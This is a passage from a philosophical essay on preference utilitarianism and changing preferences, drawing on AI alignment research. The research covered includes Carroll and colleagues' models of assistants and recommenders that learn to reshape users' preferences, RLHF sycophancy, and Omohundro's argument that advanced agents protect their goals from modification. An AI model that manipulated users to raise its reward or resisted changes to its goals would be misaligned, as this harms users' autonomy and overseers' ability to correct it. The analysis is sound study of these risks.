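| Only frustration | −5 | −49.5 | −90 |
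| Existing preferences in full, new ones only if frustrated | 90 | 45.5 | 5 |

Like Fehige's rule, the last rule recommends nine gardens and no copies, but it doesn't imply that the contented gardeners would have been no worse off if they had never been born. Since the community makes no copies in the first year, there are none to count in the second. With 1,000 units, the rule leaves the spare 910 unused. Like the others, it lets a preference prevail if it starts out strong enough, here above 90, so it also needs a cap.

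*Against Conditional Beneficence* objects to the reasoning behind such rules. Logically, "if you make a promise, keep it" is equivalent to "don't both make a promise and break it". A reason of this form is only a reason to avoid something. If all our reasons to benefit people have this form, none of them is a positive reason to want anyone to exist, however well that person's life would go.

The rule also makes it wrong to have a child unless existing people want her strongly enough, which is even less welcome. Every child will have some unfulfilled preferences, which count against creating her, while her fulfilled ones count for nothing. One could soften the rule by letting a new person's fulfilled preferences cancel her frustrated ones, though never add up to more than zero. Ordinary parents could then have children again, but Pia could also make copies again. If she uses 1,000 units for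 nine gardens and 910 copies, each copy gets 91 per cent of what it wants, which is more than enough to cancel its frustrated preferences. The copies would no longer count against the plan and Pia's own wish would count in its favour, so the spare 910 units would again go on copies.

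## What do models and studies of AI systems that influence their users show?

Developers often train an AI system to maximise a reward, a number that stands for how well its behaviour suits the people it serves. If the reward depends on how satisfied a user will be later, the system can raise it by giving her more of what she wants, or by making her want something that is easier to provide. DanielLC raised this possibility about preference utilitarianism in 2007. Training reinforces any behaviour that raises the reward, so the system can learn to change its users without anyone programming it to.

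*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant refuses if it uses single-time weighting with the date set at her first request, but places the order if it uses moving-date weighting.

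Now suppose its developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her about vegetables. So it soothes her, and she goes on eating badly. She ends up truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the first request would have been horrified.

### A model in which the user can change

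The usual mathematical model for this kind of training is a Markov decision process. It has a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions the system can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon. The reward function never changes, so the model cannot represent someone like Alice.

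Carroll and colleagues add the user's own condition, *θ*, to what the system can affect. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, replaces the single reward function with a family of them, *R*(*θ*), one for each condition the user could be in. The probabilities take the form

*T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*)

which is the chance that action *a*, taken in state *s* with a user in condition *θ*, leads to state *s*′ and a user in condition *θ*′. The system influences the user if her condition takes a different course from the one it would have taken had the system always done nothing.

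*θ* includes the user's preferences and anything else that affects how she evaluates an action, such as her beliefs and moods, because current methods of learning a reward function from people's feedback don't separate these well.

Including the user's condition in the model doesn't determine which of her reward functions to use, because she may score today's events one way today and another way next year. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by every reward function she could come to have. The developer then has to choose among those functions.

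### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to normal. Before his conversion, Bob gives each step without conspiracy theories a score of 10 and each step with them −100, even for times when he would be a believer. As a believer he gives −100 to a step without them and 100 to a step with them. Over three steps, starting with an unconverted Bob, the totals are:

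| | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| By Bob's preferences at the start | 30 | −300 |
| By Bob's preferences at the end | 30 | 300 |
| Each step by the preferences Bob has then | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

The system leaves the user alone if it uses the preferences he has at the start, but it converts him if it uses the preferences he has at the end, because it can affect what those will be.

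The last row shows the diagonal version of across-time weighting, which counts only what Bob wants at each step about that same step. It also favours converting him. Counting what he wants at each step about all three steps still favours converting him, with a total of 300, compared with 90 for leaving him alone.

Over two steps, the diagonal total is 0 for converting Bob and 20 for leaving him alone, so the system would leave him alone. Each further step raises the total for converting him by 90 more than the total for leaving him alone. Suppose Bob also has a separate wish not to be converted, which counts once. To protect him, that wish would need a strength of more than 70 over three steps and more than 700 over ten.

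One could argue that if conversion is really so bad for Bob, his original score for it should grow with the number of steps. Carroll and colleagues answer that this would amount to letting the unconverted Bob vote strategically. The converted Bob could then raise his own scores to cancel the change, and the two would keep raising their scores in response to each other indefinitely.

Their next example uses the same numbers with a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she is exercising and full of energy, she is glad of the nudges and wants them even for times when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob would let the trainer nudge Diana. But the numbers and probabilities are identical in the two cases, so no rule that uses only these can treat them differently. Carroll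 and colleagues conclude that even if each case has a correct answer, a general formula may be unable to find it. This is a problem for single-time weighting as well as across-time weighting. If preferences are weighted as they stand at the start, the system leaves both Bob and Diana as they were. If they are weighted as they stand at the end, it changes both.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose. They test these objectives on Bob's case and on an example adapted from Parfit. In that example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it.

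| Notion | What scores each step | One time or several | Bob, over three or more steps | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's preferences at that step | Several | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Her preferences at the end | One | Converts him | Pushes him until the last step |
| Initial reward | Her preferences at the start | One | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
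| Natural shifts reward | The preferences she would have had at that step without the system | Several | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her preferences at that step, but the system may not alter their course | Several | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Her present preferences, with all later steps ignored | One, reset at each step | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
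| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the developer considers correct | One set, which may have no date | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences she could come to have, each with a veto | Several, but not added up | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Initial reward is single-time weighting that uses preferences at the start. It protects Bob only because he starts out unconverted. If he were already a believer when the developers learned his preferences, the system would keep him one, and if he stopped believing, it would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again every so often might not end the lock-in, because a believer would say he wants to stay one.

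With Derek, the same objective leads the system to change his preferences. Its defenders may not expect this, since they might think a system that ignores later preferences has no reason to change them. But fulfilling Derek's ambition turns him into somebody who hates poetry, and the objective gives his later unhappiness no weight either way. The system therefore keeps encouraging him to write while he rates his life at −10 per step. Natural shifts reward leads to the same choice, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so outcomes are scored by that ambition.

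Final reward is the most permissive towards manipulation. The system would convert Bob even if there were only one step, because Bob as a believer would give conversion 100, while an unconverted Bob would give doing nothing 10. The system pushes Derek into poetry and then stops at the last step, presumably so that he looks back on the whole period with his old ambition restored.

The last notion, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" (the UD in the name) if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the user could come to have. The system picks one of these policies that no other beats under one reward function without scoring lower under another. In their example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both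 would prefer either one to staying stuck, so the system may encourage either. The rule compares scores only within each reward function, so it doesn't need a common scale.

Under ParetoUD, the trainer may not nudge Diana, because the tired Diana objects. Constrained real-time reward also rules out the nudge, since any successful nudge would change what she wants. An assistant that followed either rule could do little for someone who hoped it would help her change, unless it followed ParetoUD and all her possible selves agreed, as in Taylor's case.

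ParetoUD also conflicts with the restriction to existing preferences. It lets a plan be ruled out by preferences that the user would have only if the system acted in a certain way, even if the system never will. For example, the preferences Bob would have if the system made him a believer can block a plan even if the system never makes him one. A preference utilitarian who adopted the rule would have to explain why merely possible preferences can rule out an act but can't count in favor of one.

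### Planning again at each step

The systems described so far that use the user's initial preferences keep using them for the whole period. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues instead let the system plan again at every step from the preferences the user has by then, which is moving-date weighting. Bob then stays a believer or unconverted, whichever he was at the start. But Derek's assistant pushes him towards poetry while he is ambitious and stops once he is unhappy.

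This is better for Derek than endless encouragement, but he still becomes an unhappy poet before the assistant changes course. The assistant also has an aim at the first step that it will later abandon, which is the instability Wei Dai described. Carroll and colleagues note that Parfit's present-aim theory, the view that it is rational to pursue one's current aims, may be closest to this version.

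### When the user never wants to be influenced

Real-time reward can even favour a change that the user opposes both before and after it happens. In another example, a system can influence someone or do nothing. Before any influence, she gives doing nothing 5 and being influenced 0. Afterwards, she gives them 25 and 20. Suppose the system influences her at the first two steps of three:

| | Do nothing throughout | Influence twice, then do nothing |
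|---|---|---|
| By her uninfluenced preferences | 15 | 5 |
| By her influenced preferences | 75 | 65 |
| Each step by the preferences she has then | 15 | 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 |

The user prefers to be left alone whichever preferences she has, but the across-time total is three times as high if the system interferes. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect her wishes when all her reward functions agree, and they see the case as another reason to doubt real-time reward.

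The example doesn't count against every form of across-time weighting, because it depends on the influenced user giving everything higher scores. If strength is only how much she prefers one thing to another, both sets contain the same preference, of strength 5, for being left alone. Doing nothing then fulfils it at all three steps and totals 15, while influencing her twice fulfils it once and totals 5, so the across-time sum ranks doing nothing higher, as she does.

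But a theory that ignores how much people favour what they have can't explain why Bykvist's bachelor should stay single when he would dislike his married life and like his single one. It also fails to protect Bob from being converted. Unconverted, he prefers seeing no conspiracy theories by 110, and as a believer he prefers seeing them by 200. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 3 × 110 = 330, and converting him scores 0 + 200 + 200 = 400.

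### Would looking less far ahead help?

The case for converting Bob gets stronger as the number of steps grows, so one could train systems to optimize only for the near future. Carroll and colleagues show that this sometimes helps. A system with a short horizon never learns influence that takes many steps to carry out. It also avoids influence that, like Bob's conversion, lowers reward at first and raises it only later.

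They also prove a result about long horizons, for a simple class of cases with two reward functions, no chance events and a change that can't be reversed. Suppose the system can get a higher average reward per step after changing the user than it ever could without changing her. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every best policy under real-time reward changes her, because the gain recurs at every step and eventually outweighs the finite initial loss.

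Short horizons cause problems of their own. Clickbait gets a high immediate reward but leaves users disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that optimizes only one step ahead shows clickbait, while one that plans further ahead mostly shows ordinary news. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a system that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may also learn that making people addicted increases its reward. Carroll and colleagues present this as hypothetical and say it's still an open question whether real recommender systems learn such strategies.

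It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a video site picks each recommendation by predicting how long the user will watch over the whole session. The system seems to make one choice at a time, but if its developers keep retraining it on the results and its predictions are accurate enough, its choices approach those of a system that plans the whole session.

### From the examples to real systems

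Carroll and colleagues match several training methods to the notions in the table. Training recommender systems with clicks as the reward resembles real-time reward, since people click according to what they want at the time. Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. This resembles final reward, because a rater judges an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled her. If we treat the whole answer as one step, the same method looks more like myopic reward.

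These matches depend on strong assumptions. The system must have enough information to infer what condition the user is in, different people must change in the same ways, and training must cover every condition users will later be in. Otherwise the reward function arbitrarily mixes the preferences of different people at different times. Carroll and colleagues think this would probably still reward unwanted influence, since nobody chose the mixture to strike the right balance.

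The examples show that each objective can fail, either by permitting bad influence or by forbidding almost everything. They don't show how often this happens, because they use invented numbers and no tests on users. Clickbait and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, are documented behaviours of the kind the model predicts.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites experiments on platforms' effects on their users. In one experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing what appeared in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US elections followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Both experiments support the claim that platforms affect their users. But expressing an emotion isn't the same as having a preference, and neither experiment shows that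 a platform gained by making people easier to satisfy.

### How steady are moral judgements without an AI?

We can't tell how much a system has changed someone without knowing how much she would have changed anyway. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how steady people's answers to one kind of moral question are over a few days. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient's description gave eight facts, including number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and expected gain in years of life.

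Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed all the attention checks, and the results cover the 404 who also completed at least three sessions.

On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They did so least when nearly all the facts favoured one patient. They did so more often when some facts favoured one patient and some the other, and when their choices between other pairs of patients implied that these two were close.

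Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the choices these models predicted for 10,000 random pairs. The predictions differed more when the sessions were further apart. Models trained to predict people's choices had error rates 5 to 16 per cent higher for those whose answers and fitted models were very unstable than for those who were stable in both respects. For the unstable participants, models trained on earlier answers also became less accurate over time at predicting later ones.

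Some of these changes could occur without any change in preference. A participant who slightly favours one patient, and would pick him 80 per cent of the time on any day, will depart from her usual answer in about a fifth of her responses even if her values stay the same. The falling agreement between sessions is better evidence of drift, because random answering at a constant rate would make distant sessions disagree no more than neighbouring ones. But drift can have different causes. Some participants came to use fewer of the eight facts, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were getting tired.

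Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, their average or none of these when a person's preferences change. They say it depends on whether the person has adopted new values or the change is arbitrary, and that it is hard to tell which from choices alone. If the changes are noise, averaging the answers from all sessions gives a better estimate of one stable view. If the person has changed her mind, the average mixes her present view with one she has given up. So a developer may have good reason to average answers from several dates to measure preferences, but this does not support across-time weighting as a theory of which preferences matter.

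The study is more helpful about strength. People changed their answers most where they seemed to have little preference between the two patients. A sum that weights preferences by strength gives the participants' preferences little weight in these cases anyway, though the patients themselves would care a great deal. Strong convictions that people abandon are harder for the theory, like those of the dying author or the father who lost his faith. We can't learn much about such convictions from two weeks of questions about imaginary patients.

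### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran build on the DR-MDP and propose a different aim for developers. They claim that preferences come in layers, from passing urges to lasting values, that preferences change, and that people form them partly through interaction with other people and with tools. If so, any system that people use for long will influence their preferences, and developers have to govern that influence.

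In their model, the system tries to improve the user's well-being over the whole period. Nobody can observe this directly, so the system has to estimate it, and it must do so within five limits:

- **Inner coherence:** the conflict between the layers of her preferences, added up over the period, must stay below a set level.
- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end of the period, she must not be too dissatisfied with how it went.
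- **Bounded influence:** her preferences may not move too far or too fast from the course they would take under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the system may not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs on which her preferences depend.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is about what she wants, the more it must keep her options open.

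The limit on factual errors separates Bob's case from Diana's, which have the same numbers in Carroll and colleagues' examples. Bob's new preferences presumably rest on false beliefs and Diana's don't, so a model that keeps beliefs separate from preferences can protect Bob and still let the trainer nudge Diana. The limit doesn't help with Derek, who needn't be wrong about any fact.

Kanwal and Tran assess reflective endorsement by the preferences the user has at the end of the period, so a contented believer passes the test, just as under final reward. They recognise that the result depends on when the period ends and mention that one could instead require endorsement over a stretch of time. As the test stands, only the other limits can protect against a system that wins the user's approval by changing her.

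The limit on influence measures only the size and speed of a change, so it restricts both good teaching and bad persuasion. A developer can loosen it for education by choosing a human tutor as the baseline, but the developer then makes most of the moral judgement in choosing that baseline. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where someone's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence.

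The formula also has a technical weakness, because it compares only the average preferences expected under the system with the average expected under the baseline. A system with an even chance of driving Bob to either political extreme could leave his average position unchanged and so use none of the permitted influence. A measure that compared the whole range of possible outcomes would detect this effect.

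The limit on inner conflict, as written, counts all of the user's conflict, including any she had before she used the system. Somebody who is badly torn about her life might therefore exceed the limit whatever the system did. Changing one's mind about something important may involve a period of conflict, which a strict limit would also forbid.

Kanwal and Tran argue that ParetoUD recommends inaction too readily because doing nothing always satisfies it. Doing nothing always counts as unambiguously desirable, but it can fail ParetoUD's further test, as it does in Taylor's case, where both careers are better by every set of preferences. Their broader complaint is fair, since possible selves will seldom all agree. But their own proposal could become just as cautious if developers set its limits tightly. Kanwal and Tran present it as a sketch, leave open the limits, the baseline and the measures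 of conflict and error, and report no test of it.

### Moving beyond preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton reject what they call the preferentist approach. This approach takes preferences to represent people's values adequately, treats rationality as maximising how well preferences are satisfied, and tries to align AI systems with the preferences of one or more people. They argue that preferences leave out much of the content of people's values, and that some values may be impossible to measure on a single scale. They also point out that expected utility theory, the standard account of how to act on preferences under uncertainty, doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable.

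They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on these standards. An assistant's standards could forbid it to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even if he would be content afterwards, much as we expect a doctor not to make her patients dependent on her. Developers would then not have to compare the strength of Bob's preferences before and after the change.

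A preference utilitarian can accept such standards as practical rules if following them fulfils preferences better than case-by-case calculation. To show this, she would have to add up preferences, so she would still need to decide at what time or times their strength counts. If she treats the standards as binding even when breaking them would fulfil preferences better, she has given up preference utilitarianism.

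Negotiation doesn't fully avoid the problem of time either, because people's views about what an assistant may do will change, partly because they use assistants. If everyone agrees on a standard today, but their grandchildren would agree on a laxer one after decades of using such systems, somebody has to decide which agreement the systems should follow.

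## Does fixing a date shut out moral change?

Under single-time weighting, what those grandchildren agree on counts only as far as somebody alive at the fixed date wants it to. In *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, Wei Dai asked why the people who happen to be alive at some arbitrary moment should shape the whole future. niplav worries that the rule also leaves those people no room for moral growth, because if only existing preferences count, an agent has to keep them as they are.

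Preference utilitarianism gives no reason to favour one date over another, so the choice is arbitrary, but it can change the result. An AI that fixes its own date would use the day it first managed to rewrite itself. Few of us would accept a machine that still served the preferences of everyone alive in 1800, even if it gave enslaved people's wishes the same weight as their owners'. Many people at the time had strong wishes about whom their descendants should worship and marry, and the machine would ignore what those descendants wanted unless somebody in 1800 had cared about it.

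### Relying on concern for later people

The commenter wedrifid answered Wei Dai that many people alive at the arbitrary date care about those who come later. Another commenter, Kutta, argued that present people already care about everything worth considering, including their future selves, later generations and animals. Kutta thought adding anything else would be as arbitrary as adopting a random AI's goal of making paperclips.

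How well this protects later people depends on how much the earlier ones care about them. Suppose a town of 100 people can bury toxic waste in a valley in 2030. Each prefers this cheap method with strength 2, for a total of 200. The waste will start to leak in 2150, when 1,000 people will be living in the valley whatever the town does, each wanting clean water with strength 10. If nobody in 2030 cares about these later people, single-time weighting favours burying the waste by 200 to 0. If everyone in the town cares about them with strength 1, it still favours burial, by 200 to 100.

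The number of people who will live in the valley changes the sums for 2030 only if it makes the town care more. Across-time weighting would count the wish for clean water at 10,000 for a thousand inhabitants and at ten million for a million, assuming periods of equal length.

Hanson showed how far Kutta's reasoning goes by asking in the comments why an AI should take account of anyone except its builders, given that the builders may care about other people. A preference utilitarian has to reject the idea that the builders' concern is enough for people who are alive now. In the cycling case, she counts Mary's wish because Mary has it, whether or not Rabinowicz is fond of Mary. If other people's concern for Mary isn't an adequate substitute for giving weight to her own wish, it's hard to see why it should be for the people in the valley.

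The commenters who accepted a fixed date can tolerate this because they weren't defending utilitarianism. Wedrifid's own view was that the universe should be made to satisfy his preferences. Jimmy wanted other people to have weight only to the extent that he cared about them, and regarded any further weight as cooperation. He thought it made sense to cooperate with the living because they are the easiest people to trade with.

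Another commenter, Nanani, made the more practical argument that present preferences should have more weight because we can only guess what the dead or the unborn want. But this is a reason to be careful with predictions, and some predictions are easy. We can be surer that people in 2150 will want clean water than we are about most of what strangers want today.

### Does wanting something imply wanting to go on wanting it?

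The objection about moral growth depends on niplav's claim that every stable preference implies a "meta-preference" for its own continued existence, and that an agent serving existing preferences therefore has to stabilise them. Niplav takes this from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who predicted in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification.

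He explained why in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), using the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would work against everything it had wanted before, so its present goal gives it a reason to protect that goal from change. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists the preservation of final goals as a commonly suggested "convergent" goal, one that helps achieve a very wide range of other goals.

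On this argument, the agent guards its love of books as a means of protecting books, because its future conduct affects what happens to them. It can also have a reason to change its goals when the change would serve its current goals better. Omohundro mentions an agent that adopts a desire to retaliate even when doing so harms it, and lets its enemies know so that they leave it alone. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and that a defeated one would give up some of its goals to avoid being destroyed.

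People also have no reason to guard against losing a preference if its fulfilment doesn't depend on anyone keeping it. Suppose a woman wants rhinos to survive, and rangers will protect them whatever she comes to think. Her losing interest wouldn't harm the rhinos, so her wish for them to survive gives her no reason to want to stay interested.

Like the rangers, a powerful agent that uses single-time weighting counts what she wanted at the fixed date whether or not she still wants it, so it gains nothing by making the preference last. Niplav's argument applies better to moving-date weighting, where a wish counts at the next decision only if somebody still has it. This gives people with long-term aims a reason to hold on to them. Similarly, if the agent can't bind itself to its present plan, it has a reason to prevent people from changing their minds, which could achieve much the same result.

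An agent with a fixed date would still have a reason to stabilise preferences if people could obstruct it. In the orchard example, the association might plant trees to serve the wishes of 2030, and the villagers of 2050 might cut them down. To prevent this, the association would have a reason to bring Cleo up to love trees. But if it were powerful enough to keep the villagers out of the orchard, it could let their views change and ignore them. Moral change would then be possible but wouldn't affect what the association did.

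### Marian and the blue wall

Some philosophers doubt that having a goal gives us even an instrumental reason to preserve it. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that an agent who abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to any goal she has, because by the time she would fail, the goal is no longer hers.

A critic illustrates this in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She paints all day but doesn't press the button. On the paper's view, she was never irrational, because she worked towards her goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second. The critic replies that she was irrational when she decided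 not to press the button, since she still wanted a blue wall and knew she would get one only if she kept the goal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes a "wide-scope" account that makes the paper's position easier to understand. On this account, rationality forbids having an end, believing that some means is necessary for it, and not intending the means, all at once. A person can comply by intending the means, dropping the end or giving up the belief. The usual objection is that these options don't all seem equally rational. If Marian stopped believing that walls need paint, for example, she would be consistent but not sensible.

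Another participant in the discussion puts the disagreement in terms of two things an agent might maximise. Let *s*(*t*) be the state of the world at time *t*, and let *V*ₜ be the agent's values at that time. It could maximise the expected value of either

Σ *V*₀(*s*(*t*)) or Σ *V*ₜ(*s*(*t*))

The sum on the left scores every later state by the values the agent has now, at time 0. An agent that used it would press Marian's button. The sum on the right scores each state by the values the agent has when that state occurs. The participant points out that an agent using this sum wouldn't protect its current values, and would want to give itself very easy goals immediately if it could.

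Whether wanting something involves wanting to go on wanting it depends on how a person weights her own preferences over time. Under single-time weighting, she judges her future by what she wants now, so she will try to keep her present aims if they depend on her later conduct. Under the diagonal version of across-time weighting, she wants each of her future selves to get what it wants at the time, so she won't try to keep her present aims.

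Most people probably use both standards. We don't mind if our taste in food changes, but we would mind losing our principles. A participant in the discussion mentions Gandhi, who would presumably have resisted becoming a man who didn't mind murder. This is a problem for anyone who hopes niplav's premise is simply false, because the premise is closest to the truth for moral ideals, the preferences that moral growth would have to change. People tend not to make those ideals conditional on still holding them later.

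Niplav doesn't expect much trouble in practice, because people's preferences probably aren't consistent enough to be stable. That may be too optimistic, since niplav also suggests that the agent might have to make inconsistent preferences consistent. If so, the agent could make people's values consistent and then preserve the result.

### Wanting to improve

People can have firm moral views and still want to be corrected. Suppose a farmer sees nothing wrong with keeping hens in cages. We could ask her a question like Bricker's: if ten years of reading and argument turned her against cages, which view should we follow? If she chooses the later one, her preference at the fixed date already allows for the change, and single-time weighting will respect that preference. If she thinks she would only have become sentimental, her preference will still count in favour of cages.

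There is some evidence that people want to improve. The commenter mattnewport pointed out that there are far more books on resisting temptation, such as diet books, than on learning to be content with being fat or poor. He expected people who could alter their own preferences to bring them closer to their long-term interests. LauraABJ was less hopeful, and thought an AI that followed people's changing preferences would eventually leave everyone permanently stimulated into contentment, whereas one that used the preferences of "unaltered" people living today would leave no room for growth.

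Preferences about how one's preferences should change would offer a way out of her dilemma if enough people had them. People could want an agent to follow changes that come from experience and discussion, and to ignore those that come from stimulating the brain. But if the date is fixed, later changes count only for people who wanted them to count on that date. A fanatic who is certain he is right doesn't want to be corrected, so the sum still includes his fanaticism even if he later becomes more tolerant.

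A preference utilitarian may also ask what makes a change moral growth. She can say how people's wishes in 2050 differ from those in 2030, and how strongly they hold them, but her theory gives her no basis for calling the new wishes better. Across-time weighting doesn't favour growth either, since it counts a man's preferences from his cruel years in the same way as those from his kind years. She could therefore reject niplav's objection because it relies on a standard she doesn't accept. Wei Dai's objection is harder for her to reject because it rests on impartiality between people, which is her own reason for adding Mary's preference to John's.

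### What people would want if they knew more

A fixed date would matter less if the sum used idealised preferences, meaning what people would want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. If these preferences were the same at every date, the choice of date wouldn't matter. Some moral change comes from learning facts. A parent who opposes vaccination because he thinks it causes the disease would change his mind if he learned that it doesn't, and a sum based on idealised preferences could include his informed preference before then.

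Bykvist gives reasons to doubt that idealised preferences converge even for one person. His example is his own choice between teaching philosophy in Oxford and playing the folk fiddle in Sweden. His two possible selves might still disagree even if both had every relevant fact and made no mistakes about means and ends. What a person would want with full information depends on their psychological make-up, and the two lives would give Bykvist different characters and interests.

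We could also tell each self how his attitudes would change if he got what he wanted. A bachelor who learns that he wouldn't like marriage once he was married might ask what the point of marrying would be. But Bykvist accepts this only for preferences that are conditional on their own persistence, so it doesn't help if the man wants to marry because of an ideal. His married self may have an opposing ideal and be just as well informed.

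The last resort is to guarantee agreement by defining ideal preferences as those people would have if they knew all the facts about value and cared only about what is objectively desirable. Everyone would then agree, but Bykvist points out that preferences would no longer determine what is good for a person. Something would be good for her because it was objectively desirable, and her ideal self would simply recognise this, so a preference utilitarian who took this route would have given up her theory. Ideal preferences couldn't even settle a choice between two equally desirable lives, since the ideal self would be indifferent between them.

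If two possible lives of one man can produce informed selves who disagree, we have little reason to expect agreement between people who grew up centuries apart. Being informed also doesn't make people care about one another. The townspeople of 2030 could know exactly what the waste would do to the valley in 2150 and still prefer the cheap method.

### Compromises between one date and every date

Several rules lie between fixing one date for ever and counting preferences at every time. The following table compares three of them.

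| | Changed minds | Manipulation | People born later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the date every 20 years | Count from the next reset | Works if it comes just before a reset | Count from the next reset |
| Count only changes people endorse beforehand | Count if the earlier self approved | Has to use methods people approve of | Have no earlier self who could approve |
| Count past, future and possible people equally | Old and new views both count | Makes no difference | Count, along with everyone who will never be born |

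Resetting the date every 20 years stops any generation from ruling forever. But a decision may be irreversible by the time the people it affects are counted. The inhabitants of the valley would get their full weight at the first reset after their birth, when the waste had already been in the ground for a century. The agent would also have the same reason to cancel the next reset as Wei Dai's AI would have to fix its date, so someone else would have to enforce the schedule.

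Manipulators can time their efforts to a regular schedule. In the car park example, the company could advertise just before each reset and spend nothing for the next two decades. One remedy is to use people's average strength of preference over the previous 20 years instead of their preferences on one day. The company could then win only if the effects of its campaign lasted for more than a third of that period, as under across-time weighting. Averaging would also delay the effect of honest changes of mind.

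The second rule in the table counts the preferences people have at one date, and counts later ones only if they approved of the change beforehand. Kutta came close to this view, holding that we may adjust people's preferences only as far as they currently want us to. If people had to approve of the new preference itself, the rule would exclude most moral growth, because a person who already accepted the new view would hardly need to change. Requiring them to approve of the method is more plausible. The farmer may be willing to follow an argument about hens without knowing its conclusion.

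It also matters whether the approval has to come from the original self or from the self just before each change. The father who wanted his daughter to marry within their faith would at first have been horrified to learn that he would lose that faith. But he might have approved of reading one sceptical book, and after reading it, of discussing it with a friend, and so on until he no longer believed. If each self can approve the next change, the rule lets him grow, but it also lets a patient manipulator lead someone like Bob to conspiracy theories by small steps, each of which Bob accepts at the time.

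Newborn children are a harder case for this rule, because a child has no earlier standards by which to approve her first preferences. All her later preferences develop from these, so if the sum leaves them out, she never counts. If it includes them without any test, parents and advertisers can shape them freely. Her parents could approve them on her behalf, but then the earlier generation again decides which of the later generation's preferences count.

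### Hanson's wider count

The third rule in the table is the simplest version of Hanson's proposal, which Wei Dai reported. In the comments on *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, Hanson defended counting the preferences of even possible creatures. He argued that once we ignore possible creatures, we may then ignore future ones, then animals, then people with low IQs or the wrong values, until only "you and your friends on the project" are left. He asked what other principle could tell us where to stop.

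If the count included every possible preference, whether or not anyone ever held it, nobody could gain by persuading people to change their minds. But for the same reason, what people actually want would make no difference. As RobinZ objected, every possible set of preferences has an opposite, and the two cancel out.

Bykvist makes a similar objection about the possible attitudes of one person. He then considers counting only the attitudes that somebody could bring about, and finds that even this includes too many. The numbers in the following grid are his, and the careers are added here. Each row gives the attitudes the man would have if he led that life.

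| | Life as a clerk | Life as a painter |
|---|---|---|
| If he became a clerk | 0 | 20 |
| If he became a painter | 0 | 20 |
| If he became a monk | 50 | 5 |
| Sum | 50 | 45 |

Whether he became a clerk or a painter, the man would prefer painting, so only as a painter would he favour the life he led. But when we add the attitudes he would have as a monk, the clerk's life ranks above the painter's. Bykvist sees no reason why those attitudes should decide between the other two lives if they are no better informed or more rational than the rest. The same problem would arise with possible people, who could outvote everyone who will ever live on matters that affect only the living.

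Hanson suggests breaking the tie by creating the creatures that existing ones would like to exist and then satisfying the new ones. This rule avoids this, but it gives the choice of who will exist back to those who exist at the time. If the people of 2030 wanted only obedient descendants, the rule would recommend creating obedient people and then giving them what they want. Wei Dai's question about the arbitrary date would also apply to that choice.

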